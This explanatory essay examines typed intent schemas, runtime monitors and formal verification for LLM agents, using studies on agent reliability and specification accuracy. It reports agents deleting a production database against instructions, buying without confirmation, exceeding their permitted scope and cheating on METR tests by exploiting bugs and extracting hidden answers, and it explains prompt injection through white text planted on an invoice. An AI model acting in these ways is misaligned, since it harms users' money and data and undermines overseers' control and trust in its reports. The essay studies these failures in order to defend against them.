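# Typed Intent and Formal Verification for LLM Agents: Whether They Are Needed and Which Uses Justify Them

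## What reliability means for an LLM agent, and what types and proofs can promise

An LLM agent is a system in which a large language model (LLM) chooses and orders actions, usually calls to software tools, to reach a goal. Such agents write code, handle refunds and direct robots. Unlike a chatbot, an agent can mistakenly delete a database or send money without a person acting on its output. Some researchers and engineers therefore propose typed intent, a structured record of what the agent should do, with declared types and limits that ordinary software can check before the agent acts. Others go further and propose formal verification, which shows by mathematical proof or exhaustive search that a model of a system meets an exact rule in every case the model covers. Both ideas are decades older than LLMs, and early users applied them to programs whose code fixed how they behaved.

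### One request and five ways for it to go wrong

Suppose the owner of a small firm types to an office agent, "Pay Harlow Plumbing for the March job." The program that runs the agent puts this sentence into a prompt, along with a list of tools and the inputs each one takes. The model responds with text requesting a mailbox search for "Harlow". The program runs the search and adds the result, an invoice for £480, to the prompt. The model then requests the payment tool and supplies a payee, an amount and an invoice number. The program sends these to the bank, which makes the payment. Until the program contacted the bank, everything was text that a check could have discarded.

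The same request can fail in five ways.

1. The call is malformed. The model writes "four hundred and eighty pounds" where the tool accepts only a whole number of pence. The tool returns an error, no money moves, and the agent can try again.
2. The call is well formed but wrong. The model writes 480000 pence instead of 48000, and the tool accepts it, because £4,800 is as valid a number as £480.
3. The agent misreads the request. Harlow did two jobs in March and the owner meant the other one. Payee and amount match the invoice exactly, and it is the wrong invoice.
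4. The action lies outside the agent's authority. The current account is short, so the agent first moves money out of the payroll account, which nobody allowed it to do.
5. The data contains planted instructions. A line of white text on the invoice tells any AI system that reads it to pay a different account. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

The categories overlap because planted instructions may cause some of the other failures, such as a wrong payee or an unauthorised transfer. Separating them is still useful because they need different remedies. All but the first can produce a call that looks ordinary from the information the tool receives.

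*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database against explicit instructions, and how OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. In the paper's own customer-service tests, wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation for every model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model exceeds its permitted scope when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and the newer GPT-6 Astra in 0%. However, OpenAI built the test and ran it on its own models, and the 0% result doesn't establish how often the model would exceed its scope in other settings.

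Planted instructions can also lead an agent to misuse permissions it already has. *SoK*, a survey of agent security (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), divides an agent's work into belief (what it takes the world to be like), intention (the plan it forms) and permission (what the system lets it do). Permission to read email lets an agent either summarise meeting notes or pull out password-reset links, and the text it has just read may determine which it does.

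### Capability and reliability

Reliability concerns whether an agent capable of a task will succeed again when the task is repeated or the request is reworded, and how much damage it does when it fails. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering, Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence tracks its success) and safety.

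An average success rate can hide how consistent an agent is. Suppose agent A succeeds 60% of the time on every task, while agent B always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Both average 60%. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on one task. On this measure, A scores 0.04 and B scores 1. A user can learn which tasks not to give B, but can't do the same with A, which is equally likely to fail on any task. The choice of headline number also matters a great deal for A, which has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts at a task but only about an 8% chance of succeeding all five times.

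Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on 165 open-ended general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, running each task five times. They also reworded the instructions and injected tool faults. Over those 24 months, overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and hardly any on the general-assistant tasks. Most models handled tool faults well, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

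The researchers also found that calibration improved noticeably and that the newest models broke far fewer rules. They keep safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time but does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still look fine in an average. The study is limited to two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and relies on a language model to judge violations. Its newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also predate GPT-6 Astra.

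### Fifty steps at 99%

Small error rates compound over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, chance of finishing a fifty-step task without an error. To finish 99% of such tasks without an error, it would need to get each step right about 99.98% of the time, which is roughly one error in 5,000 steps.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the task. Often neither is true. Agents recover from errors, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes the growth in the length of tasks that models complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Errors also share causes. If the agent picks the wrong invoice at step two, the next forty-eight steps are wrong too, so the task carries one large risk rather than the fifty small ones the formula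 counts. Both effects push the true success rate above 60%. But it can also fall below 60%, because agents may be less reliable in a long run than on single steps. METR, a research group in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, noted in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for any one step.

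METR's data show that an agent's successes and failures cluster by task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The same page defines the time horizon, METR's best-known measure. METR times human experts on each task and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80% on METR's suite of late 2025, a ratio of nearly eleven. Independent errors at a constant rate would give a ratio of about three (at 99% success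 per step, 69 steps against 22). The comparison is rough, because human minutes are not agent steps and the estimate is noisy, but it is consistent with tasks of equal length differing greatly in how likely the agent is to fail.

Newer estimates are longer and much less certain. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% success rate on tasks about 12 hours long, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, but only five of the 228 tasks are that long. The same article reports a range for GPT-5.6 Sol from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treats runs in which the model exploited bugs or extracted hidden answers. METR (2026) detected more such cheating in Sol than in any public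 model it had run on the same agent setup.

In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on a wider set of tests that added far longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse where the work needs judgement, and METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

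Real work looks harder for agents than the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. Success varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models. These are a company's estimates about its own research. The success rates are rising, but they are still far below what a 16-hour horizon might lead a buyer to expect.

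An 80% horizon is not a safety margin for payments. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result.

### The vocabulary of checking

Ten terms recur in the literature. The examples all come from the plumbing payment.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | The kind of value a field may hold | The amount is a whole number of pence |
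| Schema | The list of fields a record must have, with their types | A payment has a payee, an amount and an invoice number |
| Precondition | What must be true before an action | The invoice is unpaid |
| Postcondition | What must be true after it | The balance has fallen by exactly the invoice amount |
| Invariant | What must stay true throughout | The balance never drops below zero |
| Specification | An exact statement of what must or must not happen | No payment above £1,000 goes out before the owner approves it |
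| Model checker | A program that searches all reachable states of a model for a violation | It tries every order of "approve", "cancel" and "pay", and finds one that pays a cancelled invoice |
| SMT solver | A program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions | Can two payments under £1,000 together exceed £1,500? Yes: £800 and £800 |
| Proof assistant | A language and checker, such as Lean or Rocq, that tests each step of a proof mechanically | A proof that debits equal credits for any list of payments |
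| Runtime monitor | A program that inspects each proposed action and allows, blocks or changes it | It holds a £1,200 payment until approval arrives |

A checking method is sound if it never passes something that breaks the rule. Testing is not sound, because a thousand payments that obey the rule don't guarantee that the next one will. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a monitor that refuses every payment is sound. A method is complete if it never rejects something that obeys the rule.

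Even a sound proof covers only the model and the rule that went into it. The £1,000 rule in the table allows two payments of £600 to the same plumber, and it doesn't check whether the agent is paying the right plumber. If the agent has a second tool that can move money and the engineer left it out of the model, the proof doesn't cover that tool. The software consultancy Thoughtworks writes in its explainer on formal verification that a mathematically correct implementation can still do harm if the specification overlooks an important requirement. A check that passes because of such an omission is usually said to give false assurance.

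Shi and colleagues argue for a more basic limit: no checker can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will always stay within its permissions. An agent could be told to simulate an arbitrary program and delete the whole system if that program ever stops. A checker that could judge every such agent in advance could also tell whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

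The proof is correct, but engineers rarely need the general answer it rules out. They need an answer for one agent with a short list of tools and a cap on its steps. A runtime monitor has an even easier task, because it checks each action against the rule as it comes and doesn't have to predict anything. Its weakness, which Shi and colleagues also raise, is that a harmless-looking action can prepare for a harmful one.

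### Three proposals under one name

People who call for "formal methods for agents" may mean any of three things.

Typing the intent means that the agent fills in a schema-defined record before it acts. This makes the intention explicit and lets a program reject invalid fields, but it does not show that the record matches what the user wanted.

Verifying behaviour means checking actions against a specification. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) write a plan as a sequence of actions π = (a₁, …, aₙ) and the safety rule as a formula φ in temporal logic, a notation for rules about order and time. Verification checks whether the plan satisfies the rule, written π ⊨ φ. Somebody has to obtain φ first, and the system has to respond when a plan violates it, so Dantas and colleagues treat specification and enforcement as separate problems. Their safe success rate is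 the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly with a plan that satisfies φ, so an agent that does nothing scores zero even though it breaks no rules.

Correctness by construction makes bad actions impossible to produce by building the rule into the generator. One technique, constrained decoding, restricts the model's next token (a short piece of text) to those that keep the output within a grammar. A cruder technique is to give the agent no tool for the forbidden action.

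| Failure | Typed intent | Verification against a specification | Only permitted actions possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed call | Catches it | Catches it, at more expense than a schema | Prevents it |
| Well-formed but wrong call | Catches values outside declared limits | Catches it if a rule ties the value to a trusted record | Prevents it only if the permitted set excludes that value |
| Misread request | Shows the reading to a user who can correct it | Misses it, unless the result breaks some standing rule | Misses it, with the same exception |
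| Action outside authority | Gives a checker something to compare with the authority | Stops it if the rule is right and no action bypasses the check | Prevents it if the permitted set matches the authority |
| Planted instructions | Helps if the user's record is fixed before the agent reads the data | Stops the resulting actions that break a rule | Confines the attacker to permitted actions |

The third row is the weak one because if a model misreads a request, the rule it derives repeats the mistake, and every later check, however precise, tests against the wrong rule.

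Whether LLM agents need typed intent or proofs is a separate question from which jobs justify using them, but arguments about the subject often confuse the two. Agents might become reliable enough without these methods, through better models, testing, narrow permissions and human approval of important steps, yet still be cheaper to run with them. An agent might also badly need them in a job where nobody can write down the rule to enforce. The methods are justified where their benefits outweigh drawbacks such as the hours spent writing and maintaining specifications, the delay each check adds, and the legitimate actions a strict rule refuses.

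## Writing an agent's intent as a typed object

Typed intent takes the least work of the three proposals, and the other two usually depend on it, because a program can't check a plan that exists only as loose prose. A user's request seldom contains enough information to fill in the record. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) gives the example of an employee who tells a company's travel agent, "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting." The sentence leaves open which trip, when the meeting now starts, how much more the new flight may cost and whether the agent may buy it. The model will guess at any of these points that nobody has settled in advance.

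### Seven decisions behind one record

An engineer who writes the record for this request has seven decisions to make. The details here fill out Armesto and Kolb's own sketch.

1. List the actions. The agent may look up a booking, search for flights, hold a fare and draft a message. Buying a ticket isn't on the list, so the record has no way to request it.
2. Name the entities, which here are the traveller, the booking, the meeting and the flight.
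3. Give each field a type. The meeting time is a date and time with a time zone, the cabin is one of a fixed list, and the fare difference is an amount in a stated currency.
4. Add limits. The new flight has to land before the meeting starts.
5. Record where each value must come from. The fare comes from airline data less than 15 minutes old, and the rules come from the current travel policy. The booking reference comes from a lookup, never from the model's memory.
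6. Say who may authorise what. The agent may act alone on a domestic trip in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than 200. A person decides the rest.
7. Decide what happens when a field is unknown. If the meeting time is missing, the agent asks for it.

When several people have written rules for an agent, *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, puts the organisation's policy first, then the rules of the role the agent fills, then the developer's configuration. A lower source may fill in what a higher one leaves open, but it can't permit what a higher one forbids. If the developer has given the travel agent a purchasing tool but company policy bans automatic purchases, the agent may not make them. The user's request has no rank, and the system judges it against these three sources because a user may be mistaken or hostile.

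Unknown values are easy to neglect, and a schema can make this worse by requiring a field without allowing "unknown" as an answer. The model then has to fill in the field even when it doesn't know the value. *Using Vision Language Foundation Models to Generate Plant Simulation Configurations* (2026) cites an experiment by Iwanowski and Gahbler in which models required to give object locations in a structured format invented objects that fitted the structure.

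Automatic repair carries the same danger. Leoveanu-Condrei (2025), in *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design*, wraps each model call in a contract made of typed data, preconditions and postconditions. When a check fails, the software sends the error message back to the model, which fills or corrects the field, if necessary with a default value. If the repairs fail, a developer can have the software return either the model's raw output unchecked or a safe default. Unchecked output may be tolerable for a meeting summary, but an agent that moves money should stop. Leoveanu-Condrei gives no experimental results and treats the chance of satisfying a contract as something to measure over repeated runs.

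### Intent compilation and the delegation envelope

Armesto and Kolb call the process intent compilation, by analogy with compiling source code into something a machine can run. It produces four contracts, written Kₜ = (Sₜ, Eₜ, Mₜ, Iₜ), where t marks the time. S covers meaning, which is what the user is asking for and what counts as done. E covers evidence, including which sources the agent may rely on and how fresh they must be. M covers method, such as the permitted tools, the order of work and how to undo a step. I covers institutional authority, including roles, approvals and logs.

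The contracts apply to actions, each of which, in this scheme, combines an operation, an object, some content, an actor, a tool and a time. Text alone can be ambiguous. "Notify the customer" could mean drafting a message, sending it, logging it or asking for approval to send it, and an agent may have authority for only one of these.

Each contract yields a test that a proposed action passes or fails. The delegation envelope is the set of actions that pass all four:

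Dₜ(Kₜ) = {a ∈ Aₜ : σₜ(a) ∧ εₜ(a) ∧ πₜ(a) ∧ ιₜ(a)}

Here Aₜ is the set of available actions, and σ, ε, π and ι are the tests for meaning, evidence, method and authority. This π is a test, unlike the plan π in the previous section. The symbol ∧ means "and", so an action that fails any test is outside the envelope. The agent acts alone inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and escalates or does nothing outside it. Tightening a test can only shrink the envelope if the set of available actions stays the same. Adding a tool can enlarge the envelope even if nobody relaxes a test.

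A program often can't answer one of the tests with a plain yes or no, because a model has to judge whether, say, an email counts as confirmation of the new time. In these cases Armesto and Kolb admit an action if its estimated probability of passing all four tests reaches a threshold that rises with the action's severity. The check then depends partly on the accuracy of the estimate, and an overconfident model can get actions admitted that should have fallen below the threshold.

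In the rebooking listing, the agent may act alone when the trip is domestic, the cabin is unchanged and "fare_delta <= 200". If it proposes a domestic flight in the same cabin, on a fresh quote, that lands an hour before the meeting and costs 180 more than the old one, all four tests pass, so the agent holds the fare and drafts a message. If the same flight costs 220 more, the authority test fails and the agent escalates, even though that flight may well be the best one available.

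Suppose the traveller has two trips that week and the model enters the booking reference of the wrong one, again with a fare difference of 180. The reference has the right format, and the booking is real, current and hers. The action passes every test in the listing, and the agent holds a seat for a trip she never asked to change. In the formula, σ is false for this action because it isn't what she meant, but the program has only a written approximation of σ. The listing names the destination as an entity but doesn't compare it to the city of the meeting. Adding that comparison would catch the mistake unless both trips go to the same city.

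Other flaws in the listing are easier for software to find. The listing has one rule for acting alone and another for escalating when the trip is international, the fare difference exceeds 200 or there is a visa risk. A domestic flight that costs 150 more in a different cabin satisfies neither rule, while a same-cabin domestic flight with the same fare difference and a visa risk satisfies both. An SMT solver would find both combinations immediately. The definition of the envelope settles the first case, since anything outside it needs approval, but a program that ran the two rules literally would have no instruction for that case. The listing also gives no currency for the 200. Armesto and Kolb offer the listing only as an illustration, and its flaws are visible because the rules are written down.

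Their paper presents a framework but no experiments. They predict that when a request is underspecified, filling the gaps will help more, for the resources used, than letting the model reason for longer, and they predict the opposite when the request is already clear. They propose testing this on software changes, travel or procurement, and customer support or compliance. Both hold executive roles at Taller Technologies, which develops two of the systems they use as illustrations. They concede that an authorised action can still be harmful if the policy is bad, and that too many contracts could make a system unusable or shift work to reviewers.

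### Steps that are allowed singly and forbidden together

An envelope that checks one action at a time misses some violations. In Armesto and Kolb's example, an institution lets an employee draft payment instructions and approve payments, but forbids her to do both in one workflow. Each action is allowed on its own, but doing both removes the review by a second person that the rule is meant to ensure.

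Leaving out the time index, the envelope for a sequence of k actions is

D∗ = {(a₁, …, aₖ) : a₁ ∈ D₁ ∧ … ∧ aₖ ∈ Dₖ ∧ G(a₁, …, aₖ)}

where G holds the rules about the sequence as a whole, such as the order of steps, separation of duties and cumulative risk. The travel agent needs a rule of this kind too. If the vendor moves the meeting three times and each rebooking adds 180, every change stays under the cap while the trip becomes 540 more expensive.

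Checking G requires a record of earlier events, so a schema that covers only the current call can't do it. A supervisor's approval of a whole workflow may authorise a step that the agent couldn't take outside that workflow, so each step in the formula has its own envelope.

### Four levels of typing

"Typed" can mean much less than Armesto and Kolb's four contracts. Each level in this table assumes the ones above it.

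| Level | What the record declares | Rebooking error it stops | Error that still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Field names and kinds of value | "About two hundred" in a number field | A fare difference of 9,000,000 |
| Value limits | Ranges and fixed lists | The 9,000,000 | A fare difference of 180 that the model made up |
| Source | Where each value must come from | The made-up 180 | A genuine fare difference of 220, held without approval |
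| Authority | Who may do what, and when to ask | The unapproved 220 | A properly looked-up reference for the wrong trip |

The cap of 200 belongs under authority rather than value limits, because a fare difference of 220 is valid but needs a person's approval. If the schema rejects 220 as invalid and the model has to try again, the model's easiest way to pass is to write a smaller number.

agenticapi's *Typed Intents* describes a small open-source Python framework that works mainly at the first two levels. A developer declares the payload that an endpoint accepts. For an order search, the payload contains a status (pending, shipped or cancelled), a minimum total of at least zero, a customer's email address, and a limit of 1 to 100 results. The model turns "Show me shipped orders over $500 for alice@example.com" into that payload, and the framework validates it before any of the developer's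 code runs. An invalid payload produces an error by default, though the developer can arrange a retry.

However, all four fields are optional or have defaults, so the payload is still valid if the model leaves out the email address, and the search would presumably cover every customer. The address is also an ordinary string, so "alice" passes. In the same guide's example of creating an order, the application's own login code supplies the user's identity instead of the model's payload. This is typing by source, done with ordinary programming. Enforcing such sources for every parameter of a tool call is a job for a runtime monitor.

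IntentLang, an open-source specification language, adds rules about states. In its example of a money transfer, both accounts must be active and in the same currency, and the sender's balance must cover the amount. After the transfer, the amount must have moved from the sender's balance to the recipient's. IntentLang has four layers: a description in plain English, a specification that people can read and edit, a typed intermediate representation for agents, and an audit tool that traces each part of that representation back to the specification.

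The command-line checker reports "no issues found" for this example, even though the preconditions allow the two accounts to be the same one. In that case the postconditions require a single balance to both fall and rise by a positive amount, which is impossible. The checker's six passes look for undefined types, invalid fields, comparisons that are always true and similar faults, but not for this contradiction. A specification can also require a manager's approval for transfers above 10,000, but the checker doesn't validate that instruction, and other software has to enforce it.

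Copty and colleagues provide some of the few measurements of how much it helps to structure an agent's intent. They used a language model to condense each agent's policies and configuration into an Intent Profile covering its purpose, functions, tools, data and boundaries. Another model then classified 887 requests to 35 synthetic agents as benign, out of scope, abusive or malicious. Its score, which combines precision and recall and is averaged over the four classes, was 43% when it saw only the request, 45% when it also saw the raw policies and configuration, and 79% when it saw the profile instead of the raw text. On out-of-scope requests alone, the profile raised the score from 8% to 76%.

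That is a large gain from reorganising existing information, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of structure. It didn't test a plain-prose summary of the same policies, so the benefit may come from having a model process them beforehand. The profiles also appear to come from the model that screened the benchmark's samples, which could bias the results in their favour.

The gain was smaller on AgentDojo, an outside benchmark of four tool-using agents in which the simulated environment records whether an attack worked. The monitor had a 95% chance of ranking a successful attack above another run with the profile, and 90% with the raw configuration. AlignmentCheck, another monitor that compares the agent's behaviour with the user's request, scored 91% but raised far fewer false alarms at the fixed threshold the researchers chose. In all these tests the judge is a language model reading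 a structured document, so the profile provides none of a type checker's guarantees.

### No common format, and little use above the lowest level

Each of these projects has its own format. Similarly, Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found no canonical intermediate representation, meaning no agreed form that keeps both the content of an agent's plan and the structure that formal analysis needs. Existing representations lose one or the other. A trace of alternating thoughts, actions and results is easy to follow and suits checks on order, but it is complete only after the model has generated it. Tool calls embedded in running text are hard to extract because nothing clearly marks where the description stops and the execution starts. A graph of typed steps suits analysis before deployment but doesn't accommodate an agent that makes up its plan as it goes. A buyer may therefore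 need to rewrite one agent framework's rules for the next.

Adoption is easiest to show for constraints on the shape of a model's output. *Less Is More* (2026), a study of chatbots that analyse program code, describes schema-constrained JSON as a standard feature of the major model APIs. (JSON is a common text format for records, and an API is the interface through which software calls a model.) In the study's own design, the model fills in a known JSON schema, and ordinary code uses the result to build a query in a specialist language that models tend to get wrong. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) calls structured output the default interface between language models and software.

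Evidence for the higher levels is thin. The agenticapi guide gives no usage figures, and its built-in connections to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Gemini don't yet use those providers' own schema enforcement. Dantas and colleagues describe two multi-agent systems, for disaster response and wildfire monitoring, that rely on schema-constrained outputs, guardrails and a fixed order of execution. Their builders tested them and report good reliability, but didn't write a formal safety rule for either.

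### What structured output guarantees

Providers and developers use "structured output" to refer to several methods with different guarantees. A prompt that asks for JSON guarantees nothing. The version of OpenAI's JSON mode tested in *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) requires valid JSON but no particular fields. Full schema enforcement uses constrained decoding to ensure that a completed response has the declared fields, with values of the declared types.

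The response still has to be complete, and a model can reach its length limit halfway through a record. In tests by Lee and colleagues on open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), enforcement raised the share of valid JSON from 65% to 96%, short of the theoretical 100%.

Enforcement doesn't catch a call that is well formed but wrong, so *Using Vision Language Foundation Models to Generate Plant Simulation Configurations* treats correct structure as a prerequisite for use, not as evidence that the content is right.

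### Whether a strict format makes answers worse

A model might reason less well when it has to produce brackets and field names along with its answer. Tam and colleagues reported this effect in 2024, and later experiments have given conflicting results on its size and cause.

Lee and colleagues tested ten models on competition maths, graduate science, logic puzzles and writing, in JSON and three other formats. For the six open-weight models, they ran 144 comparisons with free text on the maths, science and logic tasks. Format made a statistically significant difference to accuracy in 76 of them, lowering it in 72. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost no accuracy on average when asked for a format. But enforcing XML, an older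 format for structured text, lowered GPT-5.4 nano's maths score by 59 points, while enforcing JSON raised it slightly.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about the cause. On 200 school maths problems, asking for JSON lowered the scores of three open-weight models little or not at all, while enforcing a grammar lowered them by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Lee and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B, but on competition maths, where asking for JSON lowered its score by about 9 points and enforcement by about 6 more. The difference in difficulty may explain much of the gap, since format demands are more likely to make a model fail problems it can barely solve. Neither study supports a single figure for the loss, so a team that uses an open-weight model should measure it on its own tasks.

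Fan's experiments support the explanation based on difficulty. On school maths, JSON made no significant difference to any of four models. On hard competition maths, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89% both in free text and in JSON, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 62% to 34%. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 89% to 53%, but mostly because Fan used a long schema and capped responses at 2,048 tokens, a limit Haiku reached almost half the time. It scored 84% with four times the allowance and 90% with a short schema. This helps explain why Haiku's results were different in Lee and colleagues' tests, where the schema had little more than a field for reasoning and one for the answer. Fan's also had fields for known values, approach and verified steps.

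The Sonnet result is less secure than it looks. When Fan later reran the long-schema condition, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original batch. Fan blames changes in the provider's service, but Sonnet's other conditions stayed stable, so the long schema may still have lowered its score. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model in these experiments, fell from 96% to 91% on a harder set of 133 competition problems, a difference that could be due to chance. With extended thinking, which lets the model reason before writing its visible answer, it scored 95% in JSON.

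Some studies found benefits from strict formats, or no harm. Yuan and colleagues, cited by Fan, found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which enforcing a grammar made models better at translating text into logic, because it prevented malformed answers.

The most relevant result for agents is that accuracy can fall sharply when a model has no room to reason. Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to answer the hard maths problems through a tool call. The model wrote the call's arguments without any working, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. Letting a model reason in free text before filling in the form recovered 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini. Lee and colleagues found that a separate formatting pass significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two, but used roughly twice as many tokens.

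An agent that writes typed intent should therefore work out what to do in ordinary text and then fill in a short record. Few jobs resemble competition maths, and a required format probably does less harm when the agent is copying a payee and an amount from an invoice. Lee and colleagues warn against extending their results to function calls, where a correct answer includes the correct format.

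## Checking that the formal version says what the user meant

Before software can check an agent against a rule, somebody has to translate the user's words into that rule. If the translation is wrong, every later check uses the wrong rule.

### A clean verdict on the wrong rule

Suppose the owner of the plumbing firm's client tells her agent, "No payment goes out before I approve it." Linear temporal logic (LTL), a common form of temporal logic, has symbols for "always" (□), "at some point" (◇) and "until" (U), alongside the usual "not" (¬), "or" (∨) and "if ... then" (→). For a single invoice, a model might offer either of these formulas:

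A: □¬pay ∨ (¬pay U approve)

B: ◇pay → ◇approve

Formula A means that either no payment ever happens, or none happens until there is an approval. Formula B means that if a payment happens at some point, an approval also happens at some point. Both are well formed and resemble the English, but B allows the payment to come before the approval.

| Plan | Formula A | Formula B |
|---|---|---|
| Approve, then pay | Passes | Passes |
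| Pay, with no approval | Fails | Fails |
| Neither approve nor pay | Passes | Passes |
| Pay, then approve | Fails | Passes |

An engineer who tries B on the first three plans gets the right answer every time. But when the agent later pays an invoice before asking for approval, the checker reports that it followed the rule. A schema wouldn't catch the mistake either, because both formulas use the same two valid names. Dantas and colleagues attribute this kind of false assurance to models that write valid formal statements far more often than correct ones.

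### How often models get the meaning right

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measured this gap on planning problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which splits a problem into two files. The domain file defines the possible actions and what each one requires and changes. The problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. A model receives the domain file and an English description and must write the problem file, which conventional planning software can then solve.

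The benchmark has 145,918 descriptions, each paired with a correct problem file. Zuo and colleagues generated them from templates in three simple domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Some descriptions list every fact, while others summarise, for example by asking for all the blocks to be in one tower.

Comparing a model's file with the reference word for word would reject many correct answers. In a world with two blocks, the goal "b1 is on b2" implies that b2 is on the table, that nothing is on b1 and that the robot's hand is empty. A file that lists those facts describes the same problem as one that leaves them out.

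The equivalence test therefore turns the start and goal of each file into graphs that link objects to the facts about them. It adds every fact that must hold whenever the goal is reached, then looks for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the two problems identical. The matching, written f when applied to facts, must turn one starting state into the other, s₂ = {f(p) : p ∈ s₁}, and one set of goal states into the other. When a description leaves the choice of objects open, as in "make a tower of three blocks", the test compares starts and goals separately, so any three blocks will do. Zuo and colleagues prove that the test accepts two files exactly when they describe equivalent problems under this definition.

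Of the problem files that GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% were well formed and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% were correct. So in about 70% of cases, the planning software would have solved a problem that didn't match the reference. The best score, 34.2%, came from Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model fine-tuned on examples from the benchmark.

The models misunderstood the task less often than these figures suggest. The block and ball domains don't use object types, but models kept adding them, probably because other published versions of those domains do. When Zuo and colleagues ignored this error, accuracy rose sharply. Adding types is still a mistake, though a less worrying one than getting the goal wrong.

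The 24.8% and 34.2% figures come from 2024 models, but Dantas and colleagues still cite them in 2026 as evidence that specification is the bottleneck. *PDDLCoder* (2026) notes that the benchmark used covers only three domains and supplies the domain file.

*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) applied Planetarium's test to a more realistic process. GPT-4.1 mini writes the problem file, and software checks that it is well formed, fits the domain file and has a valid solution. The same model then compares the file with the English description. If any check fails, the model can try to repair the file up to twice.

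Files that passed all these checks still often differed from the reference. The same happened in runs with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, especially on problems involving time and numerical quantities. Some of those differences may be harmless, because the comparison available for the harder problems can mark an equivalent goal as different when it lists different facts.

In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) tested how well five models translate English into temporal logic. They generated 1,475 formulas, turned them into English with fixed rules and had three models paraphrase the results. They then asked the five models to recover the formulas and counted an answer as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the original. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68% without worked examples in its prompt and 69% with a few,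 while GPT-5.5 scored 63% and 67%.

Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. Formula A has eight parts, counting each operator and each name as one, while the largest formula in this benchmark has 80. Models may therefore score above these averages on ordinary business rules. However, no model in Bayat and colleagues' tests scored above 76% on VLTL, a smaller set of simpler requirements, although VLTL's creators had reported 95% to 100%. Published accuracy is thus a poor guide to how a model will do in a different setup.

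Some of the errors also came from the English paraphrases. Bayat and colleagues inspected the paraphrases from which no model had recovered the right formula, and rewrote 29% of all paraphrases as a result. This raised average scores by 9 to 11 percentage points. Because they inspected only failures, the corrections were likely to raise the scores, but the errors they found also show that a paraphrase can lose the rule's meaning before a model translates it back into logic.

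Constrained decoding improves a formula's syntax more than its meaning. In *LTLGuard* (2026), the small model Mistral-7B wrote syntactically valid formulas 10% of the time and correct ones 7% of the time. Enforcing a grammar and supplying relevant examples raised these figures to 93% and 39%, so most of the formulas were still wrong.

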